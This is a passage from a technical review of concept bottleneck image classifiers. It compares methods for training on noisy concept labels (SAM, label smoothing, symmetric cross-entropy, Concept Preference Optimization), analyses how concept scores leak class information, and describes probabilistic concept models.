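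SAM raised accuracy on the susceptible concepts, the quarter or so that noise damages most, from 66.5% to 70.3% at 20% noise and from 39.6% to 43.7% at 40% noise. It barely changed accuracy on the other concepts. But 43.7% is still worse than guessing, so it is not surprising that the species predictions remained poor.

SAM's benefit depended heavily on the network. At 20% noise on CUB, it added 11 points with ResNet-18 and 16 with the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 4 for the main InceptionV3 model. Park and colleagues point to earlier evidence that transformers tend to converge to sharp minima, which would give SAM more to correct. At 40% noise, SAM did not restore the performance of either ResNet-18 or ViT-B/16. It also did little for some later designs. On the susceptible concepts at 40% noise, it added 3.7 points for stochastic concept bottleneck models, 0.1 for concept embedding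 models and nothing for autoregressive models.

Switching from independent to sequential training helped more than adding SAM did. At 20% noise on CUB, a sequential model without SAM reached 59.3%, 5 points above the independent model with SAM. At 30% noise, the difference was more than 18 points. Combining sequential training with SAM gave 63.5% at 20% noise and 50.1% at 30%. SAM improved joint models by an average of only 0.8 points on CUB, but on AwA2 joint models gained the most, at 5.1 points.

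### Whether flatness is the reason

Later work casts doubt on the flat-minimum explanation. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, point out that when labels are wrong, accuracy peaks partway through training and then falls as the network memorises the errors. The network is therefore most accurate long before its weights reach any minimum. Its best accuracy seems to depend on how many correct labels it learns before it starts to fit the wrong ones.

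To find the cause, they split each example's gradient into two factors: how far the output is from the label, and how the output responds to each weight. SAM's uphill move changes both. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, letting the move change only one factor at a time. Ordinary training peaked at 52.5% accuracy and full SAM at 69.5%. Changing only the first factor gave 54.1%, while changing only the second gave 69.2%, almost as high as full SAM.

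In a simple two-layer network, the second factor acts roughly like a penalty on large weights in the last layer and on large internal signals. Adding such a penalty to ordinary training raised accuracy to 60.8%, an improvement about half as large as SAM's. Baek and colleagues suggest that the penalty works by keeping the outputs small, which stops the network from becoming very confident. Correctly labelled examples then still produce a noticeable loss after the network has learned them, and wrongly labelled ones can't produce an enormous loss, so the correct labels dominate the updates for longer.

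Park and colleagues extend this analysis to a two-layer linear concept predictor and conclude that the same penalties appear. Their formula is a little less tidy than that. Write vⱼ for the last-layer weights of concept j and eⱼ for the error in its prediction. The extra term in the update of vⱼ is proportional to

eⱼ (e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + … + eₖvₖ).

Only the part containing vⱼ always shrinks that concept's weights. The rest depends on the weights of all the other concepts and can increase or decrease them. With 112 concepts, SAM therefore penalises an error-weighted sum of the weights, not the size of each concept's weights separately.

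Two differences may help explain why SAM helped so much more with CIFAR-10 than with CUB's concepts. First, random errors in CIFAR-10 are spread over several classes, as wrong species names are, while a concept has only one wrong value. Second, Baek and colleagues computed a separate uphill move for each picture, which they say is the most effective version, while Park's team describe a single move for the whole training loss. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) presents a newer variant of SAM adapted to wrong labels.

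### Label smoothing and symmetric cross-entropy

Park and colleagues compared SAM with two older methods that change the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a single wrong label can have a large effect.

Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 with, say, 0.9, and a target of 0 with 0.1, so that complete certainty no longer minimizes the loss. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term in which the label and the prediction swap places. For a yes-or-no concept, this term is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled answer. The term is bounded, and its penalties for "present" and "absent" add up to a constant, which is the condition in the theorem on symmetric losses.

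The table gives task accuracy on CUB, with the untreated results from the main experiments added for reference:

| Method | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.3% | 57.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| Label smoothing | 72.8% | 60.4% | 46.8% | 15.0% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 70.6% | 60.5% | 48.0% | 27.0% |
| SAM | 79.7% | 67.7% | 50.4% | 26.6% |

SAM did best up to 20% noise, but at 30% symmetric cross-entropy was 0.4 points ahead. That lead means little, because its results had a standard deviation of 7.5 points across runs. SAM's concept accuracy at 30% noise was clearly higher, at 90.0% compared with 81.6% for symmetric cross-entropy and 70.7% for label smoothing.

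At 20% noise, both older methods did worse than ordinary training (the untreated row), and SAM only matched it. In the main experiments, SAM beat ordinary training by 4 points at the same noise level. The results differ because the team tuned the learning rate and ρ separately for this comparison.

### Concept Preference Optimization

CPO adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method for training language models on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Ordinary training assumes that the recorded concept label is correct, while CPO assumes only that it is better than a value drawn at random from the model's own prediction. This weaker assumption is fairly safe early in training, when the model's predictions are poor.

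For one concept in one photograph, the method works as follows:

1. The program draws a value c′, present or absent, using the probabilities that the concept predictor currently gives. The draw matches the recorded label c with probability p.
2. It treats c as preferred to c′ and computes the preference loss

   L = −log σ( log [π(c)/π₀(c)] − log [π(c′)/π₀(c′)] ).

   Here π is the model's probability for a value, σ is the logistic function, and π₀ is a prior, a fixed set of probabilities that the model should not drift too far from.
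3. In most of the experiments the prior gives both values the same probability, so it cancels, which leaves

   L = log(1 + π(c′)/π(c)).

4. If the draw matches the label, the ratio is 1 and the loss is log 2, whatever the value of p. A constant loss produces no update. If the draw differs from the label, then π(c′) = 1 − p and the loss becomes log(1 + (1 − p)/p) = −log p, which is ordinary cross-entropy.

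CPO thus makes the ordinary update, but only when the draw and the label differ. If a zebra's stripes are correctly labelled and p = 0.9, CPO skips the update nine times out of ten.

The prior becomes useful when a trained model continues to learn. Penaloza and colleagues trained a model on a quarter of the CUB training data, then gave it the rest with concept labels but no species names. With an equal prior, CPO did worse when it used all the new concept labels than when it used half of them. They suspect that the concept predictor drifted away from the version the class predictor had learned to work with. Using the earlier model's probabilities as the prior fixed this.

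### Results with CPO

In the main experiments, Penaloza and colleagues trained joint models with ResNet-34, another image network. They measured concept quality by AUC, the chance that a photograph with a concept gets a higher score for it than a photograph without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

For standard concept bottleneck models on CUB, the results were:

| Concept labels | Task accuracy, cross-entropy | Task accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
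|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| Noise tied to workers' certainty | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.876 | 0.913 |
| Grouped noise, 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| Grouped noise, 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| Grouped noise, 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| Grouped noise, 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

With no added noise, the standard model trained with CPO matched an ordinarily trained concept embedding model, which has about a fifth more parameters. Task accuracy also rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on AwA2 and from 28.3% to 31.0% on CelebA. The CelebA task is deliberately hard, because the model must distinguish 256 combinations of eight attributes but has only six of them as concepts. Concept AUC on CelebA fell slightly, from 0.873 to 0.857. Unlike SAM, CPO adds little training time, about 5%.

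CPO's lead over the ordinary model was 6.0 points with certainty-based noise and 4.7 points without added noise. The 1.3-point difference is too small to show that CPO protects against this kind of noise, because the ordinary model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Grouped noise, which confuses related concepts, gives better evidence, since CPO's lead roughly doubled to about 10 points at the two highest rates. On AwA2, CPO made almost no difference to task accuracy under heavy grouped noise, where the ordinary model still performed well.

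With random flips, standard models trained with CPO lost the least task accuracy of the models tested and did much better than concept embedding models. Their concept AUC was the best or second best throughout. Correcting their concepts by hand still worked well, except at 40% noise.

### Whether the theory explains CPO's results

Penaloza and colleagues attribute CPO's robustness to the size of its updates. The cross-entropy update has size 1 − p when measured on the concept's raw score, before the logistic function turns that score into a probability. CPO makes this update only when the draw differs from the label, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its average size is (1 − p)², which is never larger than 1 − p. They conclude that wrong labels move the CPO gradient less far from the gradient the correct labels alone would give.

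The relative sizes tell a different story. Suppose the model has learned the truth and gives it a probability of 0.9. Then p is 0.9 for a correct label and 0.1 for a wrong one:

| Loss | Update for a wrong label (p = 0.1) | Update for a correct label (p = 0.9) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| CPO | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 |
| Added term in symmetric cross-entropy, before scaling | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

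CPO makes both updates smaller, but it cuts the correct label's update by a factor of ten and barely changes the wrong label's. The updates it skips are therefore mainly those from correct labels. SAM does the opposite in a linear model, where Baek and colleagues proved that it gives extra weight to examples the model already fits. With a moderate setting (a shift of 1 in the raw score), the update is about 0.96 for the wrong label and 0.23 for the correct one, a ratio of about 4.

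A smaller gradient does not by itself protect the model from wrong labels. Multiplying the cross-entropy loss by one tenth would also bring the noisy gradient closer to the clean one, but it would only slow the model's learning.

The bound holds for each label separately but not always for the average, because updates in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a model might give stripes a score of 0.9 on ten nearly identical zebra photographs, nine correctly labelled with stripes and one wrongly labelled without. With cross-entropy, the nine correct labels push the score up by 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 in total and the wrong one pushes it down by 0.9, so the average gradient is zero. With CPO, the upward push is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 and the downward push is 0.81, so the average gradient is larger than with cross-entropy and moves the model away from the truth.

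It does not move the model all the way. The two pushes balance when the probability of stripes reaches 0.75. More generally, if a share a of the labels for some kind of photograph are "present", cross-entropy settles at a and CPO, by the stated formula, settles at

√a / (√a + √(1 − a)).

With 40% noise and a concept that is actually present, these are 0.60 and 0.55. Both are above 0.5, so with unlimited data, training with either loss would identify the same concepts as present. If only this formula mattered, CPO would make the predictions less confident without making them more accurate.

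Over 100 steps of training, the noisy CPO gradient stayed closer to its clean counterpart, especially early on, but smaller gradients would be expected to do so anyway.

### Two other possible explanations

One possibility is how the program draws c′. Gradients can't normally pass through a random draw. In a footnote, Penaloza and colleagues report using hard Gumbel-Softmax, which draws a definite 0 or 1 but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Training can therefore also lower the loss by changing how likely each draw is, an effect their derivation leaves out.

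It may be a large one. Averaged over the draws, the loss for one concept is

p log 2 + (1 − p) log(1/p).

This average is 0.69 at p = 0.5, about 0.59 at its minimum near p = 0.73, and 0.69 again at p = 1. The minimum is there because a matching draw always gives a loss of log 2, which is more than a mismatch gives once p is above 0.5. Following the exact gradient would therefore stop the model at about 73% confidence in a label, even if every label were correct. This is not a strict ceiling, because Gumbel-Softmax only approximates that gradient and, in joint training, the class loss also changes the concept scores.

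The published examples fit this account reasonably well. For a clear photograph of a bird with white underparts, the ordinary model gave the concept a probability of 1.00, while the CPO model gave it 0.71, rising to 0.84 for a closer crop of the same bird. The team use these less extreme probabilities to decide which concepts a person should check first. If the draw does restrain confidence in this way, CPO may work for much the same reason that Baek's team give for SAM, which is that a network that can't become very confident is slower to memorise wrong labels. A version of CPO that blocked the gradient through the draw would test this, but the paper does not include one.

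The other possibility is that CPO gives more influence to the class labels, which also shape the concept scores in joint training. CPO weakens the concept loss, particularly for labels the model already fits, and the class labels in these experiments were always correct. The grouped-noise results suggest this explanation: as noise rose from 10% to 40%, the CPO model's concept AUC fell from 0.941 to 0.695, but its task accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The concept scores must still have contained plenty of information about the species, even though they predicted the named concepts poorly.

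Sequential training provides a partial check because the class loss can't change the concept scores. Without added noise, CPO raised the task accuracy of sequential models on CUB from 73.0% to 74.1%, a gain of 1.1 points compared with 4.7 for joint models. But on CelebA the sequential gain was 2.8 points, about the same as the joint one, so the influence of the class labels can't fully explain CPO's gains. Penaloza and colleagues did not report results for sequential models trained with CPO on noisy labels, and neither they nor Park and colleagues compared CPO with SAM.

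## Right answers from wrong concepts

Park and colleagues compared training methods on CUB at a 40% noise rate. Their independently trained model predicted 85.4% of the concepts correctly but identified only 4.0% of the birds. The jointly trained model was less accurate on concepts, at 57.3%, but identified 50.1% of the birds.

| Noise rate | Concept accuracy, independent | Concept accuracy, joint | Task accuracy, independent | Task accuracy, joint |
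|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 85.9% | 57.7% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 78.4% | 50.3% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 67.6% | 23.3% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 57.3% | 4.0% | 50.1% |

From 20% noise onwards, the joint model's concepts were less accurate than always answering "absent", which would score about 80%. AwA2 shows the same pattern. At 40% noise, the joint model correctly identified 81.7% of the animals and 57.4% of the concepts, while the independent model correctly identified 41.9% of the animals and 75.3% of the concepts.

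Flipped test labels probably don't explain the joint model's low concept accuracy. If 40% of AwA2's test labels were flipped, a measured accuracy of 57.4% would mean a true accuracy of 87%, well above the 77.8% the joint model reached without noise.

Park and colleagues attribute the result to the joint loss, which trades concept accuracy for task accuracy when the labels are poor. They did not test how the species information gets through the wrong concepts, but the likely explanation is leakage.

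### How a concept score can carry a species

American crows and fish crows are both black all over. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a joint model gives "black wings" a score of 0.62 for every American crow and 0.58 for every fish crow. Both scores are correct when rounded to yes or no. But if the class predictor computes the logit for American crow as 100(ĉ − 0.6), where ĉ is the "black wings" score, then 0.62 becomes an 88% probability of American crow and 0.58 becomes 12%. The predictor separates the species using a difference of 0.04 that has nothing to do with wings.

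The same behavior makes interventions unreliable. If a person confirms that a fish crow has black wings, the score rises from 0.58 to 1, s rises to 40, and the model becomes almost certain that the bird is an American crow.

Joint training encourages the concept predictor to encode the species because the class loss also adjusts that predictor. The class loss uses species labels, which remain reliable even when the concept labels are wrong. Independent training doesn't encourage this because it trains the concept predictor without the species labels.

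Noisy concept labels also reduce the penalty for leakage. With 40% of the labels flipped, the best score for a present concept is 0.6, and moving it to 0.62 or 0.58 raises the average concept penalty by less than 0.001. The best score for an absent concept is 0.4, and moving it to 0.52 adds about 0.03. With clean labels, the best score for an absent concept is 0, and moving it to 0.52 would add 0.73.

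This may explain how a model can get the concepts wrong but the species right. Heavy noise pushes the concept scores towards 0.5, so the small shifts that encode a species move many of them across the threshold between "absent" and "present". Those concepts then count as wrong, but the class predictor has learned to identify the species from the shifts.

### Finding leakage by taking concepts away

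Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by training models to grade arthritis on the knee x-rays from a single concept instead of the usual ten. They repeated this for each concept and compared each model with a "concept oracle", a class predictor that receives the true value of that one concept. A model that relies only on the concept should do about as well as the oracle.

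The table gives the typical error in the severity grade. The single-concept column is an average over their ten results.

| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept oracle | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The joint model lost very little when it had only one concept, so most of its information about the grade must have come from somewhere else. These x-ray labels had no added noise, so leakage can occur without wrong labels. The result depends on λ, the weight on the concept loss. The team kept the values that Koh and colleagues had used, 1 for the x-rays and only 0.01 for CUB, so training penalized concept errors even less in the bird models.

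Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect an output. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. This is weaker evidence because the team suspected that existing saliency methods don't suit concept models. But if the maps are right, independent training does not guarantee that a concept score comes from the relevant part of the image.

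Sequential training leaks too, although less. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores encode information beyond the chosen concepts and that the natural remedies only partly work. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits them with finding this in sequential models, where the class loss doesn't affect the concept predictor. The leak arises because a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no. If the concept predictor is a little less confident about black wings on one species than on another, a class predictor trained on its outputs can learn the difference.

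This complicates the earlier finding that, with noisy labels, a sequential model identifies more birds correctly than an independent one with the same concept predictor. The sequential class predictor may have learned to correct for squeezed scores, which is harmless, or it may have learned accidental differences between species. Task accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared class predictors trained on predicted concept probabilities with ones trained on true concepts. Training on the probabilities improved class predictions, but it made the concepts less accurate and correcting them less helpful. Havasi et al. attribute this to having too few concepts and to concept predictors that aren't expressive enough.

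An obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the class predictor receives it. Both crows then get a 1 for black wings, and the model can't tell them apart by that score. However, *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that rounded concepts can still leak if some of them are irrelevant to the task, because the model can use an irrelevant concept's 0 or 1 to encode other information. Rounding also discards uncertainty, since a hidden wing with a score of 0.55 becomes a definite "present".

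### Missing concepts and concept embeddings

A short concept list gives joint training a stronger reason to leak. If two species have identical lists, no rule based on the concepts can separate them, and the only way to reduce the class loss further is to let something else through. In the language of information theory, a list is complete when

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

meaning that once the concepts C are known, the image X has nothing more to add about the class Y. Flipped labels probably have a similar effect to missing ones, because a concept label that is wrong 40% of the time also says little about the species.

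In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured how a shorter concept list affects task accuracy. With a random quarter of CUB's concepts, a standard joint model's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.5%, while that of a concept embedding model (CEM) fell only from 76.7% to 74.4%. On AwA2, with a tenth of the concepts, the standard model fell from 87.5% to 76.3% and the CEM from 91.1% to 90.1%.

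A CEM copes because it gives each concept much more room. From the image x, it computes two vectors (lists of numbers) for every concept, c⁺(x) for "present" and c⁻(x) for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

ĉ = p c⁺(x) + (1 − p) c⁻(x).

The class predictor receives the mixed vectors. If a person confirms black wings, p becomes 1 and the mixture becomes c⁺(x). This vector still depends on the photograph, so it can differ between an American crow and a fish crow. Because the correction changes the concept but keeps this extra information, a CEM can respond well to corrections on ordinary photographs even though it leaks. The design also fits the earlier results with flipped labels, where CEMs kept more task accuracy than standard models but became much worse at ranking photographs by concept.

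### Putting a number on leakage

Several measures now exist, and most compare the predicted concepts with the true ones. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the class that the scores ĉ add once their yes-or-no versions c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the class. For two equally common crows with the same yes-or-no concepts, H(y | c) is 1 bit. If scores of 0.62 and 0.58 always reveal the species, H(y | ĉ, c) is 0, and the model leaks 1 bit.

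*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) builds on Margeloiu's idea of restricting the concepts. It trains one simple classifier on the first true concept and another on the first predicted concept, then does the same with the first two, the first three and so on. The leakage score is the average amount by which the classifiers trained on predicted concepts do better than those trained on true ones, counting cases where they do worse as zero. A score near 1 means heavy leakage.

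*Measuring What Matters* applies two other measures. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept has about the class compared with the concept's true value, and interconcept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts have about each other.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
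| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These results come from a single run, so the small differences mean little. The energy-based model's result shows that the measures can mislead. It scores almost zero because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, which are clean.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested an information-based measure of leakage on synthetic data with controlled leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability varied with the classifier used to estimate the information.

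Noisy labels also make leakage harder to measure. A wrong concept prediction loses some of the true concept's information about the class, while leakage adds information that the prediction shouldn't contain. A measure that subtracts one amount from the other can be near zero even when both are large. The joint models with 40% noise would be an especially hard case, and Park and colleagues did not report a leakage measure for them.

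### When the photograph is unfamiliar

Leaked information helps only while it means the same thing in use as it did in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, to photographs in the test set, which people could still recognize. They then replaced the predicted values of randomly chosen concepts with the true ones, a few at a time, and tracked task accuracy.

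Once every concept was correct, standard models did as well on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because a correction puts the same fixed number into the model whatever the image looks like. CEMs remained much less accurate on noisy photographs, because the vectors c⁺(x) and c⁻(x) still came from the damaged image. The team call this leakage poisoning. In plots of the vectors, clean and noisy photographs formed separate groups both before and after the corrections.

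They propose a compromise, MixCEM, which splits each vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

c⁺ = a⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x).

Here a⁺ is the same for every photograph, r⁺(x) carries the extra information, and H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. The "absent" vector has the same form. The model keeps 92% of r⁺(x) at p = 0.99, 53% at p = 0.9, and none at p = 0.5. The team based this idea on its observation that concept predictions became less certain on noisy photographs.

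Three further steps support this gate. One term in the training loss penalises wrong class predictions made from only the fixed parts and the recorded concepts. Training also drops some of the image-dependent parts at random, so the class predictor learns to work without them. After training, the team calibrate the probabilities, since an overconfident prediction would leave the gate open.

The tests covered CUB, AwA2, CelebA and CIFAR-10, plus the shortened versions of CUB and AwA2, with three runs each. On ordinary photographs, MixCEM's task accuracy was within about two points of the best concept model. On CUB it reached 76.5%, and 74.5% with a quarter of the concepts, almost the same as the CEM. Its concept AUC on CUB was slightly lower than the CEM's, at 0.880 compared with 0.896.

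MixCEM's gains over the CEM were largest with corrections on damaged photographs, reaching a reported figure of about 48% on the shortened AwA2. Without corrections, the benefit was modest. With 5% of the pixels corrupted on the shortened CUB, MixCEM correctly identified 29.7% of the birds and the CEM 24.1%, so both had lost most of their accuracy.

The team also tested the models on CUB bird images with misleading backgrounds. With the shortened concept list and every concept corrected, MixCEM beat an improved version of the CEM by more than 10 points when the backgrounds didn't match the species. But with the full list and no corrections, a probabilistic model did better, perhaps because it uses only fixed vectors and so has less room to encode the background.

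To judge the corrections, the team used a classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. A model that also receives the image should do at least as well. If it does worse, the leaked information is harmful. MixCEM did at least as well except on CIFAR-10 and, briefly, on CelebA. The team attributes these exceptions to noisy concept labels, which came from CLIP for CIFAR-10.

Label noise could also make the gate block too much, because entropy doesn't distinguish doubt caused by an unfamiliar photograph from doubt caused by bad training labels. With 40% label noise, the scores are squeezed to 0.6 and 0.4, which have an entropy of 0.97, so the gate would block 97% of the extra information even from perfectly clear photographs. The network might learn a larger r⁺(x) to compensate, but that would weaken the protection.

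If the damage makes a concept unrecognisable, nobody can correct it even with MixCEM, and some poisoned information may still get through.

### Whether leakage defeats the purpose

Critics argue that a model has no real bottleneck if information other than the concepts can pass through it. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that gives people concepts they can interpret, predict from and correct. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that CEMs may be even harder to interpret than standard models because their richer vectors leak more. On this view, a user who reads "black wings, hooked beak" sees a plausible explanation for the prediction but not the real reason for it.

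Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper defends only what it calls benign leakage, in which the extra information must cover what the concepts leave out, and each concept must keep its own information in a separate part that a correction can change.

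To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second class penalty to training, computed after setting every concept to its recorded value. The model then has to use the concepts properly while it fills the gaps from the image. In the main example, a model with 22 CUB concepts and 500 extra units with no assigned meaning identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent model with the same 22 concepts. Its concept AUC was almost identical (0.937 compared with 0.939), and its accuracy rose further when it received true concepts.

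The paper also checks whether the leaky model uses concepts in the same way. For each species, it compares the five largest weights in the two class predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 that matched between two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the second penalty, only 2.0 matched.

This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin concepts or corrections, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the predictions. The 500 extra units could matter a great deal together even if none of them has a top-five weight, and the 26-point gain over the independent model must come largely from them. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But the independent model's prediction follows from its concept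 scores alone, even though those concepts may be a poor basis for naming a bird. A user of the leaky model can agree with every concept and still not know why the model predicted that species.

How much that matters depends on the use. Someone sorting holiday photographs of birds could reasonably prefer the extra accuracy. The risk is greater for a radiologist who relies on the concepts to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, particularly if the x-ray machine changes. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that distribution shifts can badly affect corrections and that models may leak misleading shortcuts, but treats shortcuts as a problem for neural networks in general.

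Neither side offers much support for the joint model with 40% noise. Leakage is benign only if the concepts keep their meaning, and a concept list that is right 57.3% of the time doesn't meet that condition. The second penalty might not help, because it relies on the recorded concept values, which contain the errors.

### What to measure besides task accuracy

To show that a model is robust to wrong concepts, a paper needs to report both task accuracy and concept quality, with concept quality measured against clean labels. Both are needed because the joint model looks robust if judged only by task accuracy, and the independent model looks robust if judged only by concept accuracy. For concept quality, AUC or the average of the accuracies on present and absent concepts is better than plain accuracy, because a model can get a high plain accuracy on CUB by answering "absent".

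It also needs a comparison with a class predictor that receives only the true concepts, preferably with a shortened list. On the full CUB list, true concepts nearly determine the species, so even a model with leakage would gain little accuracy. With one x-ray concept, the joint model's advantage was obvious. A leakage score can add detail if someone also checks whether the class predictor can bypass the concepts, as in the energy-based model.

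Finally, the tests should include corrected concepts on unfamiliar inputs. Park and colleagues measured joint training on ordinary CUB photographs, so the 50.1% doesn't show how it would do on blurred photographs or new backgrounds. The most informative figure for those inputs is the accuracy after every concept is set to its true value. If that accuracy is much lower than on familiar photographs, the class prediction still depends on something in the image that correcting the concepts cannot fix.

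## Two class predictors that allow for doubtful concepts

Better training makes wrong concepts rarer, but a concept predictor will still be uncertain about a tail outside the picture. Class predictors handle this uncertainty differently. An ordinary one multiplies the concept's score by the same weight whether the score is 0.5 or 0.99. A probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM) instead uses a range of possible values for the concept to predict the class. A class-level prototype classifier (CLPC) compares the whole list of concept scores with a stored pattern for each class.

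### Three ways to use one uncertain concept

In the zebra example, the class predictor computes the score s = 4p − 2 from the probability p of stripes, and the logistic function σ turns the score into a probability of zebra. If p is 0.7, there are at least three ways to continue:

| Method | Calculation | Probability of zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0.7 up to "yes" | σ(4 × 1 − 2) = σ(2) | 88% |
| Insert 0.7 | σ(4 × 0.7 − 2) = σ(0.8) | 69% |
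| Average over both possibilities | 0.7 × σ(2) + 0.3 × σ(−2) | 65% |

Rounding ignores the 30% chance that the animal has no stripes. Inserting 0.7 accounts for this uncertainty, but treats the animal as 70% striped. Averaging weights the two possible cases, a striped animal (88% zebra) and a plain one (12% zebra), by their probabilities. The last two results differ because the logistic function is nonlinear, so its value at the average input is not the average of its values at the two inputs.

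The gap of 4 points is small, but it grows with the concept's weight. With the score 20p − 10, inserting 0.7 gives zebra 98%, while averaging gives 70%. Inserting can therefore give the class a much higher probability than the only concept it depends on. The choice of method can also change the predicted class. With the score 4p − 3, inserting 0.7 gives zebra 45%, while averaging gives 53%.

Averaging is reliable only if the 0.7 is well calibrated and the class predictor is right about animals that definitely have or lack stripes. Inserting the 0.7 is easier to defend after sequential training, because the class predictor has then learned from similar scores.

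For a full list of concepts c = (c₁, …, cₖ), the average runs over every combination of yes and no:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c) P(c₁ | x) P(c₂ | x) … P(cₖ | x).

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) analyses models that compute this sum exactly. That is possible for a traffic sign described by its colour, shape and symbol. But CUB's 112 concepts have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, so a program has to average over a random sample of them. With a sample of 50, the result in the zebra example would typically be off by about 5 points. The formula also multiplies the probabilities as if the concepts were independent, although many bird features occur together.

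Chen and Zhao proved that, with exact averaging, a change to the image can shift the probability of any class by no more than the sum of the shifts in the concept probabilities. If only the probability of stripes changes, falling from 0.7 to 0.5, the probability of zebra can fall by at most 20 percentage points. With inserting and the steep score 20p − 10, the same drop lowers it from 98% to 50%. The guarantee is weaker for long lists of concepts, because 112 changes of 0.01 add up to more than 1.

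### How a ProbCBM passes doubt on to the class

*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces the ProbCBM for photographs in which a concept is hard to see. An ordinary concept predictor gives a concept about an animal's belly a single score, even when the photograph shows only the back. A ProbCBM gives each concept a distribution over possible positions, which should be wider when the photograph is less clear.

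The calculation works as follows:

1. For each concept, the network outputs the centre μ and the variances v of a normal distribution in a space with 16 dimensions. The space also contains two learned reference points, or anchors: z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent".
2. The program draws 50 points z from the distribution. Each point gives the concept a probability that depends on which anchor is closer,

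   σ( a [ ‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖ ] ),

   where a is a learned positive number. The concept's probability is the average over the 50 points.
3. To predict the class, the program joins one point from every concept into a long list. A linear layer turns the list into a single point h in another space, where each class has its own anchor. The closer h is to a class's anchor, the higher the probability of that class.
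4. The program repeats this for all 50 sets of points and averages the class probabilities.

If every cloud is narrow, the 50 versions of h are nearly the same and the model gives a confident answer. If the cloud for wing colour is wide and that concept matters, the versions of h vary more, and the model may divide the probability among several species. Kim and colleagues measure a concept's uncertainty by the size of its cloud, calculated as the geometric mean of the 16 variances. They calculate the class's uncertainty in a similar way from the spread of h.

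This differs slightly from averaging over yes and no, because a point can land between the two anchors. The class predictor then receives a half-present concept, much as it does when a model inserts 0.5. In Kim and colleagues' plot for buff-coloured legs, two photographs with hidden legs had large clouds between the anchors.

The size of a cloud is also separate from the concept's probability. Suppose (in one dimension, with invented numbers) that the anchors are at −1 and 1, that a is 5, and that a cloud is centred at 3. Nearly every point in the cloud is then beyond the "present" anchor, and the probability is practically 1 whether the standard deviation is 0.1 or 0.5, although the variance is 25 times larger in the second case. A ProbCBM can therefore rate a concept as both almost certainly present and highly uncertain, which would confuse a person deciding what to check.

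The concept predictor trains first, using the usual cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty that keeps the clouds from shrinking to single points. The class predictor then trains on the drawn points, with about half of them replaced by the anchor for the recorded label so that it does not learn too much from wrong concepts. An intervention likewise replaces a concept's cloud with the correct anchor, which reduces that concept's uncertainty to zero.

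### Tests with hidden image regions

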